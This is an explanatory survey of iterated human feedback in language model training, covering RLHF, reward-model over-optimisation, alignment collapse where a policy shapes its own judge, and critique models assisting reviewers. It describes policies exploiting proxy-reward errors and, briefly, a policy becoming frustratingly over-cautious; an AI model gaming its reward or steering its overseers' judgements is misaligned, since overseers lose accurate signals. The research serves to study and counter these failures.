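# Ongoing Human Feedback in Training and Using Language Models

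## What a feedback loop is, and why one round of training falls short

A language model writes text one fragment at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers first train it to predict a very large amount of existing writing. This gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't make it reliably do what a user asks, so developers add a stage in which people judge the model's outputs and training pushes it towards the kind they preferred. In the simplest version, this stage happens once, before release. In a feedback loop, it repeats. The model produces outputs, a person or an automated system judges them, and the judgements change what the model does next.

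Suppose a tenant asks a model to summarise a twelve-page lease. The model writes two summaries, one that reads smoothly but omits the clause letting the landlord end the lease at a month's notice, and a clumsier one that includes it. A reviewer checks both against the lease and picks the second. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that summaries like the second become slightly more probable, and the developer puts the adjusted model back into service to summarise the next lease. The loop has four steps: proposing, judging, updating, and returning the changed model to use.

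Either a person or a learned judge can evaluate the outputs. A learned judge is a model that developers have trained or prompted to do this in a person's place. Updating usually means changing the model's parameters, but sometimes it only means adding a correction to the text the model reads. Researchers call the model that produces the outputs the policy, because they treat it as a rule for producing outputs from inputs.

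### One pass through the pipeline

The standard way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number (the reward) for each attempt and shifts towards attempts that receive higher rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how RLHF was used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

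The researchers first had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers using a set of about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an answer with a single number. Finally, the policy, the language model being trained, answered 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to produce answers with higher scores.

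Comparisons are the usual raw material because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, point out, people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

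With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about a 73% chance that the reviewer prefers A. A gap of 2 would give 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the recorded choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the reviewer preferred A and 1.31 if the reviewer preferred B, so surprising choices change the scores more.

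The result is a proxy reward: it stands in for the judgement one cares about and can differ from it. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some of them predicted the choices of the others with about 70% accuracy. A policy that chases such a score without restraint will find its mistakes, so the reinforcement learning step maximises the reward minus a penalty:

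average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy in training and π₀ a frozen reference model, in this case the model trained on demonstrations. The logarithm's average over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving. If the policy is eight times as likely as the reference to write an answer, the logarithm is about 2.1, and a β of 0.1 lowers the answer's reward by 0.21. Ouyang and colleagues updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at each update.

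One round of training achieved a great deal. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to that GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the comparison and reinforcement learning steps "can be iterated continuously" by collecting new comparisons of the current best model's outputs, but most of their comparisons used outputs from models trained only on demonstrations.

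Many later experiments replace parts of this setup. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that drops the separate reward model. It puts the policy's probability ratio, π/π₀, into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward and trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for one prompt and computes each output's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than expected for that prompt. The advantage is the output's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four outputs scoring 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, while the policy learns nothing from a group with identical scores. PPO needs a critic, an extra model that predicts the expected reward, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy updates, notes that GRPO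 avoids training and storing one.

### How fixed feedback goes stale

On-policy data are outputs that the current version of the model produced. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that reinforcement learning researchers use the term only for data from the latest version of the policy, while teams that collect preferences use it more loosely for outputs from the current family of models. In a one-off pipeline, the policy keeps producing new outputs during reinforcement learning, but their scores are based on human judgements of an earlier model's outputs.

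The policy can move very far from the starting model. Dong and colleagues cite a training run at Anthropic in which the policy's outputs became, on average, more than e^25 (roughly 70 billion) times as probable as under the starting model. The reward model then has to score text that its training data hardly contained, and Dong and colleagues conclude that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough to find the best policy.

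Over-optimisation means training against a proxy reward past the point where true quality stops rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because paying people to rate outputs throughout training would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

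For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n outputs and the proxy picks one, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is not the penalty coefficient above). The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula with data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different form with the same rise and fall.

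Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The KL penalty helped less than its role in the objective would suggest, because runs with the penalty followed the same curve of gold score against distance and only stopped earlier on it. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings, but it is consistent with how the penalty works, which is to limit how far the policy moves without correcting the reward model.

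Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is an expensive remedy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. When log M is the smaller, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by only about 40%. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow no faster than log M, since optimisation beyond that point risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

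Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model over that range of M. For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0% and a straight line only 57%, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. The derivation assumes that the pairs were chosen without information about how good the outputs were. They leave adaptive collection, where earlier results guide what to compare next, to future work. Their ceiling therefore applies to a fixed dataset and does not show how much a continuing loop could gain.

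### Errors that compound

Even with a perfect judge, a model trained on fixed examples has trouble on long tasks, because its early mistakes lead it into situations the examples don't cover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this problem for programs that learn by imitating an expert. If a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. One factor of T arises because the first error can come at any step, and the other because each error can lead to mistakes at every later step. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 mistakes for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200.

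Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), adds the situations the learner itself reaches to the training data. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the record. The learner then performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

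With enough rounds, the bound on extra cost becomes uTε plus a constant, which grows linearly with the task length T if u stays fixed. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It stays small when the expert can recover within a few steps. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u can grow with T, and the improvement over plain imitation disappears. The error rate ε now also covers the situations the learner itself reaches, so some policy of the kind being trained must be able to imitate the expert well there too.

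In an experiment with a racing game whose track floats in space, a learner trained only on a human's driving kept falling off however many laps it saw, because nearly all the laps were alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of how to get free. DAgger collected those situations, and the learner learned to get free.

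The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program read a word letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next. This task is the closest of the three to how a language model works, because each fragment the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. However, DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert, who must supply the right action in every situation the learner reaches.

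### Feedback while the learner trains

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), published two years before DAgger, required less of its trainers, who only watched the program and signalled approval or disapproval. The program fitted a model of the person's signals and chose the action that the model predicted the person would reward most. Nine people trained it to play Tetris. By the third game, when the self-taught programs in the comparison had hardly begun to improve, it was clearing about 66 lines per game. After thousands of games, the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than TAMER ever did. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the play any further. Knox and Stone also pointed out a problem that no fixed dataset can handle: trainers raise their standards as the learner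 improves, so the program has to give recent signals more weight.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined live feedback with a reward model, and is the direct ancestor of RLHF for language models. Three processes ran at the same time. A policy controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game, and trained on the rewards that the reward model predicted. People compared pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and its updated parameters were sent back to the process running the policy. People made comparisons less often as training went on, with the rate roughly halving each time the elapsed training doubled.

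People judged less than 1% of what the policy did. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, people taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a skill nobody had written a reward for. Results on the Atari games were more mixed.

The researchers then removed one component at a time, using simulated labels instead of human ones. When they kept only the comparisons from the beginning of training, performance was poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless, repetitive volleys. The early reward model had captured only part of the goal, so the policy learned only that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".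 Games differ greatly from open-ended writing, but the experiment isolates the effect of the feedback's timing, which comparisons between finished language models rarely do.

Fresh feedback can reach a language model at three points. The first is between training rounds, when developers collect judgements of the latest version's outputs and retrain the reward model before continuing. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) warn in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that naive retraining can reinforce the errors the policy is exploiting. The second is between the steps of a single task, when a person or a process reward model, which scores individual steps, can catch a mistake before later steps build on it. The third is during use, when users rate or edit outputs, a person corrects the model as it works, or the model pauses to ask a person for information or a decision.

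## Retraining the judge as the model changes

The direct remedy for a reward model that has gone stale is to collect judgements of the current policy's outputs and train it again. Iterated online RLHF makes a routine of this. "Online" means that labels arrive during training, on whatever the current policy produces, whereas offline methods learn from a dataset that somebody finished collecting beforehand. One round has four steps:

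1. The current policy writes two or more outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. A person or a learned judge picks the better output of each pair.
3. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons, usually together with earlier ones.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the new reward model's score minus the KL penalty, and the next round samples from the resulting policy.

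Published versions run this cycle anywhere from once a week to once per prompt, and each round adds between one comparison and many thousands. Some compare random outputs, while others select pairs expected to improve the reward model most. A learned judge that supplies labels can learn from experts' written criticism as well as from choices between pairs. How much old data remains in the reward model's training set also matters a great deal, as does whether the policy continues from the last round or restarts from the original model.

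### Weekly rounds with human labels

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran the loop at Anthropic with paid crowdworkers. The workers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two replies.

The case for repeating the process came from a test of the reward models. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, then diverged, and the reward model used in training scored the policy higher. The researchers blamed the dataset, which had too few high-quality outputs to teach a reward model the difference between good and very good. A policy trained to score highly would supply such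 outputs.

Over about five weeks, the team gave the crowdworkers a new policy roughly once a week and collected 22,000 comparisons, which they added to about 96,000 earlier comparisons on helpfulness. More than half of the earlier ones involved outputs that a preliminary reward model had picked as the best of several, most often sixteen. In each round, the team trained new reward models and new policies on the combined data instead of continuing to train the old ones. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, which would narrow the data, so they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

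Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained without the online data. But the preferred model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison of two policies. One was trained on 44,000 comparisons of the original model's outputs, and the other on 44,000 comparisons drawn equally from the original, best-of-several and online data. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

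The experiment rules out dataset size as the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the online third of the data and how much from the best-of-several third. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their crowdworkers had improved during the project, which would favour the later data. The loop didn't make the reward model fully reliable either. The final version picked the preferred output 74% of the time on the original data but only 67% on the online data, because good outputs are harder to tell apart, and crowdworkers' ratings of the policies still didn't match its predictions. Others have since made the cycle much shorter. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has run one of about five hours using its users' reactions.

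### Choosing what to compare

Fresh labels help only if they tell the reward model something it could not have worked out from the old ones. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, built a theory of the loop around this point. In each round their algorithm uses two policies. The main policy is the best one given all the data so far. The second, which they call the enhancer, exists to make the comparisons informative, so its outputs need not be good. The algorithm picks the enhancer that maximises

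uncertainty = √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v )

where v is the average difference between the two policies' outputs, expressed as a list of features, and Σ is a matrix that records how much past pairs differed in each feature. Suppose the only features are length and tone, and that past pairs often differed in length but seldom in tone, so that Σ has 100 on its diagonal for length, 4 for tone and zeros elsewhere. A pair that differs by 1 in length then has an uncertainty of √(1/100), or 0.1. A pair that differs by 1 in tone has √(1/4), or 0.5, and is worth more to the reward model. A further condition stops the enhancer from moving further from the main policy than the information gained would justify.

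If the reward depends on d features, about d rounds are enough to produce a policy within a chosen distance ε of the best one, provided each round has on the order of d/ε² comparisons (ignoring logarithmic factors). The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of the same features the reward model uses. Under this assumption, the reward model can be wrong only because it lacks data, so enough well-chosen comparisons will correct it.

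Xiong and colleagues also keep the original model as the reference for the KL penalty in every round. If they measured distance from the previous round's policy instead, the small permitted steps would add up until the reward outweighed the penalty. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, their practical algorithms reached a 34.79% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a system's answers with a fixed competitor's.

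Nobody can compute the uncertainty exactly for a full-sized language model, so practitioners use rougher methods to make the outputs in each pair differ. Dong and colleagues had the policy write outputs at two temperatures (a setting for how random the sampling is) and kept the best and worst of eight as a pair. Because few academic groups can pay for continuous human labelling, Dong's team trained a reward model once on public preference datasets and used it in place of human labellers for all the ranking.

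Training ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, using DPO on all the preference pairs collected so far. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for ordinary offline DPO and 10.2% for the starting model. Scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding were nearly the same for the offline and iterated versions.

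Since the reward model never changed, training used no new human judgements after the start. The gain came from applying old judgements to the policy's own outputs. Any fault in the reward model also remained. One fault, a slight preference for longer answers, showed up early, and the trained policy's answers grew much longer. Dong and colleagues tested a length penalty to counter this. They could also raise the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.84%, but only with a large drop on the academic tests, which looks like over-optimisation. They chose the version to publish by having people check its answers to random prompts.

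The reason for the online advantage is not fully clear. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind found that neither broader coverage nor better outputs in online datasets could convincingly explain the gap by itself. They also found that offline training made policies better at telling which of two outputs people would prefer, while online training made them better at writing good outputs. This fits the way the data are produced, because an offline policy learns to rank text that it may never produce.

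Refitting the reward model on all the old comparisons takes longer each round as they accumulate. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using each new comparison for one update and then discarding it. In place of the old data, the method keeps a matrix, similar to Σ above, that records how precisely past comparisons have determined the parameters in each direction. New comparisons can then shift the parameters easily in uncertain directions and only a little in well-determined ones, and each round takes the same amount of time. As in the theory of Xiong and colleagues, the guarantees assume that the reward model's features can express true quality.

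### When the policy shapes its own judge

Gauthier and colleagues studied what can go wrong when the policy generates the data later used to train its judge, the reward model. They describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing outputs, and the reward model follows by fitting the labels on them.

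Write θ for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's average score minus its KL penalty. After retraining, the reward model's parameters depend on the data, and so on the policy that wrote them. Call them φ*(θ). The score the policy will get from the retrained reward model is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), and by the chain rule a small change in θ affects it in two ways:

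dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the usual one, and moves the policy towards outputs that score well now. The second accounts for how a change in the policy alters the data, which in turn alters the reward model and its scores. Standard RLHF treats the reward model as fixed during each round, so it drops the second term.

Gauthier and colleagues rewrite the second term as a bonus or penalty on each output. They use the influence function, a tool from statistics that measures how far the fitted parameters would shift if one example counted slightly more in training:

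I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(x, y)

Here ℓ is the reward model's error on output y for prompt x. Its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that would increase the error, so the minus sign gives the direction of correction. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, and its inverse makes the shift small where the other data hold the parameters firmly in place. Now let g be the average direction in parameter space that raises the scores of the policy's outputs. The effective reward is

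effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

The first part is the proxy reward, and the second reflects whether training the reward model on this output would raise or lower the scores the policy gets later. If the reward model overrates an output, labelling it will usually reveal the mistake and lower later scores, so the second part is negative. For underrated outputs, the second part is usually positive. The second part doesn't guarantee honesty, since it would also favour an output that caused the reward model to overrate everything else. It helps to the extent that accurate labels make the retrained model's scores more accurate.

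Suppose a model answers questions with factual claims, and the true quality of an answer is the number of claims minus three for each unsupported one. Four-claim answers contain no unsupported claims, six-claim answers contain one, and eight-claim answers contain two. The reward model can count claims but cannot represent whether they are supported. Its score is w times the number of claims, where w is the only number it learns. In each round, people rate the current answers, retraining fits w to those ratings, and the KL penalty limits the policy to adding or dropping at most two claims.

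The policy starts with four-claim answers, which people rate 4, so w = 1. The reward model would score a six-claim answer 6, so the policy moves to six claims. People rate these answers 3, and retraining lowers w to 3/6 = 0.5. The reward model now scores six-claim answers correctly, but it gives eight-claim answers a 4 and four-claim answers only a 2. In round two the policy therefore moves to eight claims, and true quality falls to 2.

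| Claims | True quality | Score, round 1 | Effective reward, round 1 | Score, round 2 | Effective reward, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | −4.0 | 4 | 1.3 |

Each retraining corrects the level of the scores but leaves their order wrong, because any positive w gives higher scores to answers with more claims. The effective reward ranks the answers correctly in both rounds. In round one, the score for six claims is 6, which is 3 too high. The gradient of the error is 3 × 6 = 18, H is 4² = 16 because the current data consist of four-claim answers, and g is 4. The second term is therefore −4 × 18/16 = −4.5, so the effective reward is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. A policy trained on the effective reward would stay at four claims in round one. If it had already moved to six, the effective reward in round two would move it back to four.

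Two other changes could break the cycle in this example. One is to keep the old ratings and let the reward model learn a constant to add to every score. The old and new ratings together would then fit a line that slopes downwards, and the policy would return to four claims. Without the constant, keeping the old ratings is not enough, because the best fit to both sets of answers is w ≈ 0.65, which is still positive. The other change is to collect comparisons. A reviewer shown a six-claim and a four-claim answer side by side would pick the shorter one, which would push w below zero. Gauthier and colleagues derive a matching second term for comparisons, so their theory does not depend on absolute ratings, although this example does.

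The general failure has been called alignment collapse. The policy shifts toward outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those outputs either reinforces its errors or happens after the policy has moved on to new errors.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the missing term back to the policy's objective with an adjustable weight. The exact term is impractical for large models because H has as many entries as the square of the number of parameters. They replace H with the identity matrix and g with the gradient for the output in question. For a reward model trained on ratings, this leaves

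correction = −(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where U is the output's true quality and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily retraining can change its score. An overrated output gets a penalty and an underrated one a bonus.

This "relaxed" version needs U, which nobody knows before labelling. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from how scores change between successive versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered an output's score, the reward model had probably been overrating it, so the change in score can serve as the correction. For comparisons, the method uses the change in the gap between the two outputs' scores.

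In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, standard training approached the best policy and then drifted away, while relaxed FPO reached it. A much larger reward model largely prevented this drift in standard training. Storing the last 500 examples instead of the last 50 did not reliably help, but keeping the entire history brought standard training close to the best result.

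The language model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as the policy. The reward model was a separate pretrained network with only its final layer trainable. A frozen copy of the Llama model supplied preferences in place of people, favoring whichever response it assigned the higher probability. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt, and the method under test picked one for the policy to imitate. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

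Relaxed FPO beat standard training in 440 comparisons and lost in 256, a win rate of 63.22% without ties. However, it used the simulated labeller's preferences when choosing responses, which standard training could not do, so part of its lead may come from better information. Lookahead FPO did not use those preferences, and it beat standard training by 242 to 201, or 54.63%, with 374 ties. A one-sided test put the probability of a lead at least that large arising by chance at about 3%. Each method was trained only once. The comparisons did not include the starting model, so the results show that the correction helped but not that standard training had made the model worse, and the evidence for collapse comes from the simulations.

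The derivation also assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Without this, φ*(θ) may not be well defined. Gauthier and colleagues checked the small neural network at 81 points during training, and the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all of them. The simplified correction still pointed in almost the same direction as one that used H, which supports the simplification but not the convexity assumption behind both corrections. Their simulations also collapsed when the reward model was too weak to represent true quality, but the theorem does not assume that the reward model is this weak.

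### Evidence that retraining helps

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round. It used the same kind of setup as Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. The proxy reward models had only 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Each of four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and most configurations were run with eight random seeds.

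After one round, the policy's gold score dropped below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. When the judge was retrained and the policy restarted from the original model each round, the fourth-round gold scores stayed positive even at high divergence. The proxy and gold scores also moved closer together, with most of the improvement coming by the third round. Some over-optimisation remained. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full spread of scores instead of the averages, the mismatch between proxy and gold scores grew again at high divergence in every round.

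They also varied which comparisons and reward models were reused between rounds. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Using only the newest comparisons, or a constant-size mixture of old and new, gave smaller gains. Averaging the successive reward models was no better than using the latest one alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, combining their scores worked almost as well as training on all the comparisons.

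Whether the policy started fresh each round mattered even more. In one set of runs, the policy continued from the previous round and the reward model trained on a constant-size mixture of data. The policy over-optimised again in round two, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. When the policy started fresh each round, with the same mixture of data, it improved in every round.

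These results are compatible with alignment collapse because the loops differ in what they remember and where the policy restarts:

| Loop | Labels from | Rounds | Reward model trains on | Policy starts each round from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Roughly weekly for about five weeks | All comparisons so far | The original model |
| Dong and colleagues | A fixed reward model | 3 | Public data, once only | The last policy, with the KL penalty tied to the original model |
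| Wolf and colleagues, best version | A gold reward model | 4 | All comparisons so far | The original model |
| Gauthier and colleagues, language model test | A frozen language model | 500 | The newest comparisons | The last policy |

The loop in Wolf and colleagues' experiments improved even though its reward models had a hundredth of the gold model's parameters, so a weak reward model is not enough to cause collapse. The difference is more likely due to keeping old data and restarting the policy. Old comparisons include outputs that the policy no longer produces, so a reward model trained on them still learns that those outputs were better. Restarting the policy discards whatever it learned from the last reward model's mistakes. The loop that Gauthier and colleagues tested on a language model did neither, and training their small simulated reward model on its full history removed most of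 the problem.

This account has gaps. Wolf and colleagues say their continued runs failed because a heavily optimised policy produces such similar outputs that it has little to learn from in further training. That is different from a policy influencing its own judge, and neither group ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. Dong and colleagues continued from the last policy without losing performance and halved their training time by doing so. But their reward model never changed, so the policy could not influence it, and tying the penalty to the original model limited how far the policy could drift over several rounds.

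Restarting also limits how much a policy can gain from a long series of rounds. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started each round from a point between the previous round's starting and final parameters. Performance improved steadily, and more so with larger reward models, but it did not match full restarts within four rounds, and the method could not recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

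The case for keeping every old comparison also rests on simulated labellers whose standards never change. Knox and Stone's trainers raised their standards as the learner improved. If labellers do the same, some old labels would mislead the reward model. Bai and colleagues used human labellers. They kept their old data and retrained from scratch, but did not test either choice against the alternative.

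## Sharing the judging between people and models

Every round of retraining needs fresh judgements, but people can supply only so many, and they miss more mistakes as outputs become longer and more technical. Developers have divided the work between people and models in three ways. A model can write a critique, a list of an output's flaws, to help a person judge it. The other two ways reduce the number of judgements people have to make. A router can send some outputs to people and the rest to a learned judge, or an expert can judge a small number of outputs while a learned judge imitates the expert on all the others.

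### Critiques that help a person judge

Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a language model could find flaws for people to check. They trained a model on human examples to summarise passages and criticise summaries. Reviewers then wrote as many criticisms as they could of summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

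To check whether the extra criticisms were just false ones that reviewers had accepted, the researchers had people write some summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, only slightly below the 73% for unassisted reviewers.

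The critiques also changed the ratings that a reward model would learn from. Unassisted reviewers rated the model's own summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average and found problems in 54% of them, while assisted reviewers rated them 4.9 and found problems in 78%. Assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. All reviewers were instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so unassisted reviewers might have caught more by reading all of it.

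McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code and trained the critic with RLHF. Their model, CriticGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that read a question and a code answer and attached comments to the parts it found faulty. Most of its training data came from bugs that people had inserted on purpose:

1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug and described the bug as a code reviewer would.
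2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and tried a trickier bug if it did not.
3. The contractor ranked three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and PPO trained the critic against it.

Contractors ranked critiques more reliably when they knew where the bug was. Without a known bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did much worse.

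CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On bugs that an earlier reviewer had caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques were about as thorough as the model alone and invented fewer bugs, though still more than people working unaided.

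The trade-off between missed and invented bugs is adjustable. CriticGPT's search procedure generates 28 samples for each answer and keeps the critique with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique has two comments and scores 2.0, and another has four comments and scores 1.4. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.8, and the procedure keeps the shorter critique. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 3.0 and 3.4, and the procedure keeps the longer one, which is more likely to contain both the real bug and a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would produce the best labels for training.

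The evidence that critiques improve labels is weaker than the evidence that they find bugs. The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate run without critiques, second reviewers did so in 6% of cases. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

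In a stricter test, where the right answer was known, contractors had 20 minutes to tell a correct solution to a hard programming problem from an incorrect one. The critiques made no significant difference. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing critiques that described bugs that didn't exist. Because of the cost, OpenAI did not test whether training a policy on the assisted labels improved it.

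### Code review in live use

By late 2025, OpenAI had built a successor to CriticGPT for working programmers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that can search a project's whole codebase and run the code, whereas CriticGPT saw only short snippets. As of October 2025, the new reviewer handled more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI.

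The designers wanted comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would waste an hour, a comment takes five minutes to check, and the trust lost to a false alarm is as bad as losing another ten minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. At 20%, it is worth 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 minute, so the reviewer should not make it. This rule makes the reviewer miss some real bugs, but it gives programmers more reason to keep reading its comments.

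Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for a learned judge that supplies rewards during training. This judge should catch as many mistakes as possible, since no person has to check its false alarms. It can also use extra information about the task, while a live reviewer has to infer what the programmer intended. They train the live reviewer as a separate task because a policy optimised too hard against an over-sensitive judge may learn a style so cautious that it frustrates users.

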